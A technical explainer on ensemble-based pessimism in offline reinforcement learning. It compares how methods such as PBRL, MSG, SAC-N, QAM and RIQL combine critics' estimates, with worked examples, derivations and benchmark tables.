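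Bai and colleagues start the coefficient β_ood at 5.0, lower it linearly for 50,000 steps, and then decay it exponentially towards 0.2, because both the values and the disagreement are inaccurate early in training. Suppose three critics value 80% power at 14, 11 and 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.45. Subtracting β_ood times this from each value, and replacing negative results with 0, gives targets of 1.8, 0 and 0 at the start of training and 13.5, 10.5 and 7.5 with the final coefficient.

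The cut-off at zero makes sense when returns are positive. If every reward were negative, all the correct values would be negative too, and the formula would raise the estimates. A user with such rewards would have to change the formula.

The policy update uses the minimum of the ten critics. Using their mean instead could make training unstable on medium-replay data, and using the maximum did worse because it overestimated values.

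PBRL used the same settings for all 15 simulated robot datasets. It scored 74.4 on average, or 76.7 with random priors, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3+BC, which is TD3 with a term that keeps the policy near the logged actions. The next table gives the scores averaged over the three robots.

| Dataset type | TD3+BC | PBRL | PBRL with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 15.3 | 17.8 |
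| Medium | 63.8 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Medium-replay | 62.4 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Medium-expert | 99.6 | 104.4 | 104.9 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 103.7 | 105.1 |

PBRL gained most on data from mediocre policies and nothing on expert data, where staying close to the logged data is already a good strategy. Some results varied widely between runs, as on hopper's medium data, where PBRL averaged 75.3 with a standard deviation of 31.2. The original SAC-N results average 82.5 on the same 15 datasets, but SAC-N took three times as many training steps and much more tuning. PBRL's coefficients didn't transfer to every task, and Bai and colleagues chose different ones for the Adroit robotic hand.

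### What PBRL's ablations found

The second loss was essential. PBRL performed poorly without any sampled actions, but sampling two per state was enough for a clear improvement. Bai and colleagues also tried replacing this loss with penalties on large weights, limits on how steeply the network's output can change, and low starting values. None worked well, although some raised the score on medium-replay data for a while before it collapsed. In linear problems, the penalty on large weights controls extrapolation, so its failure here is further evidence that the linear theory doesn't carry over to networks.

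An LCB in the TD target may still work by itself, because Bai and colleagues only tested values of β_in up to 0.1. Taking the minimum of ten critics corresponds to a β of about 1.67, and SAC-N worked on halfcheetah with ten critics and no extra loss.

Within the tested range, β_in hardly mattered on medium data, but it did matter on medium-replay data, where the best values were between 0.0001 and 0.01. The best constant β_ood was 1.0 on medium data, which come from a single policy, while 0.1 or 0.01 was adequate on the more varied medium-replay data. A large constant lowered the values of logged actions too, and the decaying schedule was a compromise that worked on both kinds of data. Six, eight and ten critics reached similar final scores, but training was steadier with more critics.

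In another ablation, Bai and colleagues set the target for the sampled actions to zero, the most pessimistic choice their formula allows. The critics' values then fell close to zero for both logged and unseen actions, and the policy performed badly. The tabular case shows why this can happen. Suppose an action has n logged records whose targets average 10, and ten artificial records with a target of zero are added. The estimate becomes 10n/(n + 10), which is 0.9 for one logged record, 7.1 for 25 and 9.8 for 400. Rarely logged actions lose nearly all their estimated value even if they are good. In a network, the zero targets also lower the estimates for similar actions that have many records.

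Artificial records have a second drawback. In the table, they raise the count from n to n + 10, so the calculated standard deviation of an action with no real records drops to about 0.3, although nobody has learned anything about it. The extra certainty is justified in the linear theory because the artificial targets there are correct, but PBRL's targets are guesses.

### A stronger penalty on top of the two-critic minimum

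*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, AAMAS 2026) uses a simple version of the rule. Its target is the minimum of the critics minus α standard deviations. With the two critics that TD3 normally has, the minimum is already an LCB with β = 1, so the target is an LCB with β = 1 + α. Soffair and Katz tested α from 0.1 to 1, which would correspond to β from 1.1 to 2.

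For offline learning, they added the penalty to TD3+BC and tested it on four simulated robots. The table gives the average percentage improvement over TD3+BC.

| Dataset type | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.1 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Medium | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Expert | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

Every setting helped on average, with almost no extra computation. The best settings gained between 3 and 5 points of normalised score. However, more than half of the gain on expert data came from one robot, whose score had a standard deviation of 21 across runs. Soffair and Katz also averaged each run's best score, which someone without a simulator can't identify.

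They recommend a larger α for noisier data. Their results only partly support this, because the best α was lower on medium data than on expert data. They also found that the penalty reduced disagreement among the critics, and took this as confirmation that it works as intended. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because critics can also agree more closely when their values are smaller or when they share an error.

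### Coefficients for flow and diffusion policies

Many recent methods use flow or diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Such a policy can represent several different good actions in the same state, whereas SAC's standard policy has a single peak. This flexibility also gives flow and diffusion policies more ways to exploit errors in the critics.

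*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used the LCB only to update a diffusion policy and left the TD targets without a penalty. In a small test problem, the agent had to find the best state in two moves, and most of the data came from low-reward states. Combining an entropy bonus with an ensemble gave the best results over five runs, and the LCB reduced the variation between runs. The bonus encourages unseen actions, so the LCB is needed to keep the policy from choosing those with uncertain values.

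Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (QAM), use the LCB in a shared TD target, with ten critics and β = 0.5. The policy starts from a model of the logged actions and shifts probability towards those with higher values, so both this starting point and pessimism keep it near the data. On 50 OGBench tasks, QAM averaged 44 and its best variant 46, compared with 40 for ReBRAC. Li and Levine gave the other methods ten critics and the same β, so the scores are evidence for QAM's policy update, not for the LCB. Their sensitivity tests found that ten critics worked better than fewer, but did not vary β.

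Their formula for the standard deviation puts 1/K outside the square root, where K is the number of critics. Taken literally, with K = 10, this makes the deduction √10 times smaller, so the stated β of 0.5 is equivalent to about 0.16. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) adopts the same 0.5 but uses the usual formula for the standard deviation. Anyone who copies a coefficient from a paper should check how the code computes the standard deviation.

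Ghanem and Ghogho's method, ENQ, adds up the rewards of four logged steps before using a critic's estimate, so it subtracts the penalty once every four steps. QAM subtracts it once every five steps in tasks where a robot arm handles objects, because its policy chooses five actions at a time. With k steps per backup, the total deduction for a constant standard deviation s is βs × γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). The next table uses the usual definition of s and the discount factors that Ghanem and Ghogho call conventional for these tasks.

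| Method and task | β | γ | Steps per backup | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL, simulated robots | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.0s |
| QAM, object handling | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 9.7s |
| QAM, ant mazes | 0.5 | 0.995 | 1 | 99.5s |
| ENQ, object handling | 0.5 | 0.99 | 4 | 12.2s |
| ENQ, giant ant maze | 0.5 | 0.995 | 4 | 24.7s |

These totals are only a rough guide, because disagreement isn't constant and its size differs between methods. PBRL's figure also leaves out its second loss. Still, the same β of 0.5 can be ten times as severe in one task as in another.

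The penalty's accumulation over long episodes may explain why several methods drop it for humanoid robots in mazes, where an episode can last 4,000 steps. Li and Levine found that β = 0 worked better in the large humanoid maze, and Ghanem and Ghogho set it to zero in both of their humanoid mazes. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning* does the same. Accumulation can't be the whole explanation, since QAM keeps β = 0.5 in ant mazes with the same discount factor. A humanoid also has 21 action dimensions to the ant's 8, which leaves more room for the critics' estimates to diverge over harmless differences between actions.

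Ghanem and Ghogho also tested how the penalty interacts with optimism elsewhere in the algorithm. ENQ fits an upper expectile of the four-step targets, an average that gives more weight to high outcomes. This stops poor decisions later in the log from making a good first action look bad, but it can also overvalue actions that were followed by good luck. In a cube-stacking task with strong random disturbances, a very high expectile combined with β = 0.5 succeeded 89% of the time, the best result in the comparison, because the LCB offset the expectile's optimism. With lower expectiles, the same penalty was too cautious and reduced success. The test covered one task with four runs per setting, and the runs included a million steps of online practice after the offline training.

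Increasing the number of critics from two to ten with β unchanged raised ENQ's success rate on a group of cube tasks from 51% to 78%. The success rate of a competing method that uses the plain mean rose only from 52% to 59%. The difference appeared during the online phase, so it may not hold in purely offline learning.

### Penalising the policy's actions without measuring disagreement

The idea behind PBRL's second loss has returned in a simpler form. Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, developed a faster version of QAM's policy update, called SQAM. It relies directly on the slope of the critic at the action that the policy proposes, so an error there does immediate harm. They therefore add this term to the critic's loss:

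c[ Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_logged) ]

Minimising it lowers the value of the policy's action relative to that of the logged action. The coefficient c is 0.3 on nine of the ten groups of OGBench tasks. SQAM succeeded 75% of the time across all 50 tasks, compared with 68% for TRQAM, the next-best method, and 35% for QAM. On the hardest cube tasks, SQAM succeeded 54% of the time, and no other method exceeded 19%.

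Dong and colleagues tried other ways of restraining the critic on two groups of cube tasks. Training it only on logged actions, or penalising the distance between the policy's action and the logged one, helped little. This agrees with the finding in PBRL's ablations that the critic needs correction at the actions the policy proposes. But part of the benefit is specific to SQAM, because the same term helped TRQAM much less.

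Unlike PBRL's loss, this term is just as strong when all the critics agree. On the easiest cube tasks, a large c lowered the offline score, so Dong and colleagues switched the term off there. Weighting it by the critics' disagreement might avoid this harm, but only if the critics agree about the good actions in those tasks. Dong and colleagues did not test that variant. *UNIQ* calibrates its coefficient to the data instead of fixing it in advance.

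## Where to apply the rule: shared targets, separate targets or the policy update

An algorithm with several critics can combine their estimates when it computes TD targets, when it updates the policy, or when the trained policy picks an action. A value of β that works for one of these steps can be much too large or too small for another.

With a shared target, all the critics move towards the same number:

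y = r + γ G(Q′₁(s′, a′), …, Q′_N(s′, a′))

where G is the aggregation rule. SAC-N works this way, with the minimum as G, and uses the minimum again in the policy update. With separate targets, each critic uses only its own estimate of the next value:

yᵢ = r + γ Q′ᵢ(s′, a′)

The program then applies the rule only in the policy update, changing the policy to increase G(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)). At deployment, the rule can rank candidate actions without affecting training.

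### How penalties add up

Suppose the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 at every step, γ is 0.99 and the rule is the LCB with β = 1. With a shared target, the deductions add up to 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99.

With separate targets, the program subtracts nothing during training. Each critic makes its own error at every step, and its estimate for the first state contains the discounted sum of these errors. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent from step to step, their variances add up, and the spread between critics is

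√(0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.99/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 7.0

If instead each critic repeats the same error at every step, the errors don't cancel and the spread is 99. Real critics are probably somewhere in between, because a network that overrates 80% power on one cold morning is likely to overrate it on the next. A correlation of just 0.1 between the errors at any two steps raises the spread to 32, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 70.

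The shared target therefore subtracts as much as if all the errors were perfectly correlated. Separate targets can also lead to a large deduction, because the policy update multiplies the accumulated spread by β. With β = 8, the deduction is 56 for independent errors and 792 for perfectly correlated ones.

Theoretical algorithms also subtract a penalty at every backup, because their proofs work one backup at a time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one example, pessimistic value iteration, by Jin, Yang and Wang. If each penalty is at least as large as the error of its backup, a backup with the true rewards and transitions never lowers the cautious estimate. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) explains that higher inputs to a backup never give lower outputs, so further backups can't lower the estimate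 either. Repeated backups lead to the policy's true value, which must therefore be at least as high as the cautious estimate.

This argument holds only if the penalty is large enough for every state and action. That is not guaranteed with a neural network, because fitting a lowered target for one logged action also changes the estimates for other actions and sometimes raises them.

### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

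Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out the consequences for very wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy. Let X stand for the logged state-action pairs, R for their rewards, and X′ for the pairs (s′, π(s′)) whose values enter the targets. Once critic i has fitted its targets Yᵢ exactly, its estimates for X′ are

Qᵢ(X′) = δᵢ + CYᵢ

The entry of C in row p and column q is how much the estimate for next pair p rises when the target for record q rises by 1. The term δᵢ is the effect of critic i's random starting weights that remains in its estimates at X′ after training on the log. Its average across critics is zero, and A lists its standard deviation at each pair in X′.

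With separate targets, Yᵢ = R + γQᵢ(X′). Substituting this again and again gives

Qᵢ(X′) = M(CR + δᵢ), where M = I + γC + γ²C² + …

The matrix M carries rewards and errors back through repeated backups. The sum converges if γ times the norm of C is below 1. With β = 1, the lower confidence bound is then

separate targets: LCB = MCR − (standard deviation of Mδᵢ)

With a shared target, every critic has the same Y, so the critics differ only by δᵢ in every round, and their standard deviations stay at A. The target is Y = R + γLCB, which leads to

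shared target: LCB = MCR − MA

Both formulas contain the same term MCR, which is the ensemble's mean without any pessimism, but their penalties differ. Separate targets propagate the errors first and then measure their spread, so the penalty can't be negative. A shared target measures the spread first and then propagates it, so the penalty can be negative if C has negative entries.

Such entries arise from ordinary extrapolation. If a critic is a straight line through its values at 20% and 40% power, its value at 0% is 2Q(20%) − Q(40%), so raising the target at 40% by 1 lowers the estimate at 0% by 1.

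For a complete example, take two records with zero rewards, γ = 0.5 and A = (1, 4). Let C be zero except for an entry of −1 that links the first next pair to the second record. Without pessimism, both values are 0. A shared LCB works as follows:

1. The second next pair has a mean of 0 and a disagreement of 4, so its LCB is −4.
2. The target for the second record is 0.5 × (−4) = −2.
3. The entry of −1 reverses the sign, so the mean for the first next pair becomes +2.
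4. Subtracting that pair's own disagreement of 1 leaves an LCB of +1.

The rule was meant to lower the first pair's value, but it adds a bonus of 1. In the formula, MA = (1 − 0.5 × 4, 4) = (−1, 4), and subtracting −1 adds 1.

With separate targets, critic i's error for the first pair is δ₁ − 0.5δ₂. Its standard deviation is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2 if the two terms are independent, and between 1 and 3 for any correlation, so the first pair always receives a penalty.

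If C has no negative entries, the shared penalty can't become a bonus. It is then at least as large as the separate penalty, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The comparison of 99 with 7 is an example. A shared LCB can therefore be too pessimistic where errors would cancel and too optimistic where the network extrapolates with the opposite sign.

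### What the theorem leaves open

Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that separate targets always give pessimistic estimates. These estimates are below the ensemble's mean, but they may still be above the true value. If the critics value 80% power at 14 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 10, the LCB with β = 1 is 13, which is still 3 too high. An extrapolation error that all the critics share is part of MCR, and neither kind of target removes it.

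The theorem also covers only the LCB, not the minimum, and only a policy that doesn't change during training. It assumes infinitely wide networks with a particular scaling of the weights. In the experiment with a gap in the data, that scaling almost eliminated disagreement between very wide networks, so the theorem describes networks that would be poor at detecting missing data.

To check that bonuses occur outside hand-made examples, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated random problems with linear critics. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, γ was 0.5, and every dataset had five episodes of five steps. States, actions and rewards were all random normal draws. They repeated this 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which training was liable to diverge. In 221 runs, the shared LCB gave a bonus to at least one state-action pair.

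So bonuses don't require a contrived matrix. But the figure of 221 doesn't indicate how common they are in practice. Each run had only 25 transitions for 60 input dimensions, and one pair out of 25 was enough for a run to count. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the bonus, and a small bonus on an action that the policy would never choose does no harm.

Shared targets looked adequate in another small problem, the task with a gap in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained 64 critics on it. Separate targets gave the right pattern of uncertainty. The shared LCB with β = 2 and the shared minimum both came close to the lower bound from separate targets.

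### MSG and its experiments

Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives each critic a separate target and updates the policy to increase the mean minus β standard deviations of the critics' estimates. The critics' loss can also include a term similar to CQL's, with weight α.

In the antmaze tasks, the policy first imitated the logged actions for 50,000 steps and then continued training up to 2 million steps. The values of β were 4 and 8, much larger than those usually used in a target. With four critics, an LCB with β = 4 is lower than every critic's estimate whenever they disagree, because β exceeds √(N − 1) ≈ 1.7.

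| Antmaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Large ensembles help most clearly in the large mazes. On the large "play" dataset, the best result with 64 critics used α = 0, which turns off the extra term. Small ensembles benefited more from that term and were more sensitive to the settings. MSG's scores are for the best of eight combinations of β and α on each dataset, and a user can identify the best combination only with a simulator. The CQL and IQL scores come from those methods' own papers.

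Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the separate targets with a shared LCB or a shared minimum by changing only two lines of code. Both versions failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. These tests had two runs per setting instead of MSG's five, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

On 12 datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, the results were more mixed. With four critics, the shared LCB did much worse than MSG and worse than a single critic, while the shared minimum matched MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's scores fell considerably on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's hardly changed. The appendix, however, describes the shared minimum with four critics as no better than a single critic.

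### Why SAC-N could still succeed

SAC-N also uses a shared minimum, and An and colleagues reported excellent scores for it on the same three robots, so sharing a target doesn't by itself prevent good performance.

The number of critics may explain part of the difference. An and colleagues chose N for each robot, while Ghasemipour and colleagues used 64 for all of them. For halfcheetah, where SAC-N used 10 critics, 64 may make the value estimates too pessimistic. But that doesn't explain poor results on hopper, where SAC-N needed at least 200. SAC-N's entropy bonus may also mean that it needs a stronger penalty than a method that starts by imitating the logged data.

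The tasks matter too. The running robots receive a reward at every step, so each target contains new information from the log. In antmaze, the value of the starting position depends on a long chain of backups from the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues rescaled the rewards there to −2 per step and +2 at the goal, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal in 300 steps is then worth about 10 points more than never reaching it. An extra deduction of 0.11 per step along the route would cancel that advantage, and with a shared LCB and β = 4, an extra disagreement of 0.027 per step is enough to produce it. With separate targets and independent errors, the same disagreement would reduce the route's LCB by only about 0.7. But if each critic repeated the same error at every step, the deduction would again be about 10, even with separate targets.

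The shared LCB may also have been tested unfairly, because Ghasemipour and colleagues appear to have given it the same β values as MSG, 4 and 8. When the penalty is applied in the target with γ = 0.99, it accumulates to 396 and 792 standard deviations if the disagreement is constant. Li and Levine's QAM uses a shared LCB with β = 0.5 in ant mazes and performs well, helped by a policy that stays close to the logged actions.

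A large β can't explain why the shared minimum with four critics failed, because that minimum subtracts only about one standard deviation per step. Tarasov and colleagues saw a similar failure in their reruns, where SAC-N and EDAC both scored zero on every antmaze task. But SAC-N was the best method on maze2d in the same reruns, so long routes are not always a problem for it.

Excess pessimism seems the most likely cause of the antmaze failures, because even small deductions from the value estimates are enough to mask such a distant reward. The bonus predicted by the theorem could also contribute. Scores can't distinguish these causes, because a policy fails in the maze whether its values are far too low or too high in the wrong places.

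### The policy update when the targets are already cautious

MSG has to apply almost all of its pessimism in the policy update. Bai and colleagues expected PBRL's policy update to need little further pessimism because their method already penalises the critics during training, both in the targets for logged actions and through the extra loss on the policy's own actions.

Bai and colleagues compared the minimum, mean and maximum, and their results mostly support this, because the mean performed reasonably well despite some instability. The minimum still did best, and they suggest that it protects the policy from occasional high values caused by imperfect fitting. So even pessimistic critics have errors that can distort a policy update without this protection, but the choice between mean and minimum matters less than it would with uncorrected critics.

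They also tested where in the target to apply the penalty. Subtracting the disagreement about the next action worked better than subtracting the disagreement about the logged action from its reward, and doing both brought no improvement. The critics' estimates for logged actions differ little, so the penalty on the reward is small and has little effect.

PBRL's targets are a compromise between shared and separate ones. Differences between critics accumulate as in MSG, but by the reasoning behind the theorem, the common penalty of 0.01 standard deviations can still change sign. In the example with the entry of −1, if δ₁ and δ₂ are independent, the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.02 for the first pair. This bonus is negligible because the policy update then subtracts a multiple of that pair's standard deviation of 2.2.

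### Pessimism about each state or about the whole policy

A rule that takes the lowest estimate at every state can combine contradictory predictions. Suppose two critics predict how many points a heating policy will score over one day. The first predicts 2 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, and the second predicts 8 and then 2, so both predict a total of 10. Taking the minimum separately for morning and afternoon gives 2 + 2 = 4, a total that neither critic predicts.

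The minimum taken state by state is never higher than the worst single critic's value for the whole policy. To see why, treat each critic i as a complete description of the building, with its own rewards and transitions. Let Tᵢ be a backup under that description and Qᵢ the policy's resulting value, so that TᵢQᵢ = Qᵢ. The state-by-state rule uses the lowest result at each state, T_min Q = minᵢ TᵢQ. Hence

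T_min Qᵢ ≤ TᵢQᵢ = Qᵢ

Backups preserve order, so applying T_min repeatedly can only lower the estimate further, until it reaches its final value, Q_min. Therefore Q_min ≤ minᵢ Qᵢ. Real critics that share one log and one target are not complete descriptions of this kind, and negative extrapolation can break the inequality for them, as it did in the example with two records.

Whether 4 is a sensible estimate depends on what the critics are uncertain about. If the morning depends on the boiler and the afternoon on the sun, both could go badly. If both depend on how well the walls hold heat, and good insulation helps in the morning but causes overheating in the afternoon, they can't both go badly.

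MSG combines its critics in the policy update but not in the targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues would ideally maximise the lower confidence bound (LCB) of the policy's average value over many states. For practical reasons, MSG maximises the average of the per-state LCBs instead. This average is never higher than the ideal objective, because the spread of an average is at most the average of the spreads.

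Some theoretical methods apply pessimism only once. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes an approach that evaluates a policy with whichever plausible parameters give the lowest value for the initial state. The penalty then applies to the policy's total return, without taking the worst case separately at every state.

Even then, it matters whether the program chooses the policy or the worst case first. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) describes both versions. Policy-centred pessimism finds the worst plausible value of each policy and picks the policy for which this is highest. Value-centred pessimism finds the plausible value function whose best achievable value is lowest, then follows the policy that is best under that function.

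They illustrate the difference with one state and two actions:

| Plausible value function | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In this example, the first value function assigns 1 to x and 0 to y, and the second assigns 0.49 to x and 0.51 to y. Policy-centred pessimism picks x because its worst value is 0.49, compared with 0 for y. Value-centred pessimism selects the second function because its best value is lower, 0.51 rather than 1, and so picks y. Choosing y loses 1 point if the first function is correct, while choosing x loses only 0.02 if the second is correct.

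In another of their examples, one function assigns actions x, y and z values of 1, 0 and 0.99, and the other assigns them 0, 1 and 0.99. Action z is never the best under either function, but it is always within 0.01 of the best. A method that follows one of the two functions will never choose z.

Methods use the value-centred version because they often have no alternative. An estimate of only the optimal value isn't enough to work out what an arbitrary policy would earn under each plausible function. Liu and colleagues show that this is a real limitation. In one of their constructions, two groups of states have the same optimal value, but in one group only an action missing from the data achieves it. Even though the correct value function is known to be one of four and the data cover the best policy well, a program can lose about a full point by entering the wrong group, so choosing a group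 at random loses about half a point on average. Avoiding this loss can take a very large dataset if the rewards that distinguish the groups are almost equal.

They therefore split a policy's loss into two parts. One comes from errors in estimating the values, and the other from the difficulty of finding a single policy that does well under every value function still under consideration. More accurate critics reduce only the first part.

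Their analysis concerns sets of plausible functions with statistical guarantees, not ensembles of neural networks, but the point about the order of operations also applies to ensembles. Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over critics for each action and then the maximum over actions, so it would pick x in the table. A program that first found each critic's best action, and then used the one from the critic with the lowest maximum, would pick y.

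The worst case can also refer to regret, the loss compared with the best option. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that maximising the worst-case return and minimising the worst-case regret can lead to different policies. Suppose that both critics estimate the value of 40% power at 10, while one estimates 60% at 9.9 and the other at 15. Maximising the worst-case return selects 40%, because 10 is higher than 9.9. Minimising the worst-case regret selects 60%, because staying at 40% could forgo 5 points, while moving to 60% risks only 0.1. Liu and colleagues' own method uses regret. SAC-N, PBRL and MSG all use returns, which is one reason they may reject a good action whose only drawback is uncertainty.

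### Choosing an action at deployment

An agent can also wait until after training to apply the rule. It generates several candidate actions for the current state and executes the one with the highest pessimistic value estimate. The user can then change β without retraining.

However, more candidates also mean more chances to pick an overrated action. If all the candidates are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 1.5 on average with 10 candidates and by 3.0 with 500. GEM, the method by Wang and colleagues, considers about a thousand candidates and therefore scores each with

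LCB + w × (normalised log-likelihood of the action in the data)

A separate model of the logged actions supplies the likelihood. GEM normalises it by subtracting the average over the current candidates and dividing by their standard deviation, so the weight w has a similar meaning in every state and for any number of candidates. The two terms guard against different errors, since critics can give similar but wrong values for an action far from the data, and their values can differ for an action that is common in the data.

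*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical example, R-LLMC. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, chosen from 25 possible combinations. A critic with two outputs then ranks the proposals. It gives priority to those on which the outputs nearly agree, and among these prefers the highest estimated value.

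The language model limits how far the critic can move the treatment away from normal practice. If the model proposes a combination with probability p, that combination appears among N samples with probability at most Np, so the final policy can't choose it more often than that. With eight samples, a combination that the model proposes once in 1,000 times would be chosen at most 0.8% of the time.

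Pei and colleagues estimated an improvement of 0.214 over the clinicians' policy (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300) from past records of patients held out of training. No patient received treatment from the system. Their control experiments support attributing the gain to the selection step as a whole, but they don't establish how much the preference for agreement contributed. An ensemble of two outputs is also very small, and if the outputs share most of one network, they may agree even on treatments that are rare in the records.

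Pessimism at deployment can't correct critics trained on inflated targets. If an overestimate has spread through training, all the critics may share it, so subtracting their disagreement changes little. R-LLMC reduces this risk by training its critic only on the values of logged actions.

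## Quantiles, medians and medians of means

A critic's estimates can also be far too low, for instance because its training diverged, and some of the logged records may be wrong. One critic like this makes the minimum far too low, while a quantile rule can discard a limited number of such estimates.

### How many failures a rule tolerates

Suppose each critic independently has a 5% chance of giving a far too low estimate. With five critics, the minimum is far too low 23% of the time, the second-lowest estimate 2.3% of the time and the median 0.1% of the time. With fifty critics, the minimum is far too low 92% of the time. Adding critics to make the minimum more cautious therefore also makes it more likely that a single bad estimate determines it.

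The median is robust but not pessimistic, since half of the critics' estimates lie below it. In the earlier example with three unseen heater settings, ranking by the median of three critics reduces the average surplus only from 0.5 to 0.39, whereas ranking by their minimum removes it. An offline method that uses the median therefore needs another safeguard against unseen actions.

If a faulty thermometer has corrupted a third of the log and all five critics train on the whole log, they can all make the same mistake, and the median will then make it too. Handling bad records calls for a training loss that limits the influence of each record, or for training each critic on only some of the records.

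### RIQL: a quantile for corrupted data

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested how existing methods cope with corrupted data and then developed a more robust one, RIQL (robust IQL). They corrupted 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay datasets of the three simulated robots, changing the state, action, reward or next state one at a time. Random corruption adds noise of up to one standard deviation to each dimension of a state or action, and replaces rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption searches the same range for the change to a state or action that most lowers a trained EDAC agent's value estimate, and flips the sign of rewards. They then ran the finished policies in an uncorrupted simulator.

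The table gives average scores over the three robots. The first four rows are for random corruption.

| Corrupted part | Imitation | EDAC | MSG | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Average, random | 23.7 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 43.6 | 60.0 |
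| Average, adversarial | 20.5 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

On average, neither EDAC nor MSG did noticeably better than plain imitation. EDAC was robust to wrong actions in the data, but wrong states or next states reduced its score almost to zero.

RIQL builds on IQL, which never estimates the value of actions outside the dataset. IQL learns a value V(s) for each state as an expectile, which weights squared errors by 0.7 where a logged action's value exceeds V(s) and by 0.3 where it falls short. The critics are all trained towards r + γV(s′). The policy is trained to imitate the logged actions, weighted by exp(3(Q − V)). This weighted imitation seems to be the main source of IQL's robustness. When Yang and colleagues kept the expectile but trained the policy with the critic's gradient instead, the score under mixed corruption dropped almost to zero.

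They also proved that corruption lowers IQL's performance by at most an amount proportional to √(ζ/n), in addition to the loss from ordinary imitation errors, where n is the number of records and ζ measures the total corruption. This bound shrinks as the dataset grows only if the corrupted share shrinks too, and the proof assumes that the value function is correct.

RIQL makes three changes to IQL. The first is to rescale every dimension of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using both states and next states. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

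The second change replaces the critics' squared error with the Huber loss. If x is the difference between target and estimate, the loss is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Beyond δ the loss grows in a straight line, so a record with an enormous error pulls no harder than one with an error of δ. Suppose five records of the same state and heater setting have targets of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −90, the last because of a corrupted next state. The squared error leads to their average, −10. The Huber loss with δ = 1 leads to 9.75, where four upward pulls of 0.25 balance one downward pull of 1. A smaller δ makes the loss more like the absolute error. (The paper's appendix describes this the wrong way round.)

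However, the Huber loss treats a corrupted record and a real disaster the same way. If this setting really wrecks the boiler one time in five, the correct value is −10, and 9.75 is dangerously wrong. Yang and colleagues' accuracy guarantee for this loss assumes that the extreme errors average to zero, and deliberate corruption can easily violate that assumption.

RIQL's third change is to replace IQL's minimum of two critics' estimates with a quantile of three or five, both when it fits V and when it weights the imitation. With a single critic, IQL did worse under most kinds of corruption but better when the next states were wrong. Wrong next states produce a few extreme targets, and repeatedly taking the minimum then drives the values down without limit.

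This quantile applies only to logged actions, whereas the rules in SAC-N, PBRL and MSG target unseen ones. Critics tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so a low quantile reduces those records' influence on the policy. For example, a record with Q − V = 0.5 has an imitation weight of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. If disagreement lowers Q by 0.5, the weight falls to 1.

RIQL interpolates between estimates, and in 13 of the 24 settings behind the table, the lowest critic still gets at least half of the weight. The 10% quantile of five critics is 60% of the lowest estimate plus 40% of the second-lowest, and the 25% quantile of three critics is the average of the two lowest. In the other 11 settings, RIQL uses the second-lowest estimate or the median of five critics, so a single failed critic can't make the result too low.

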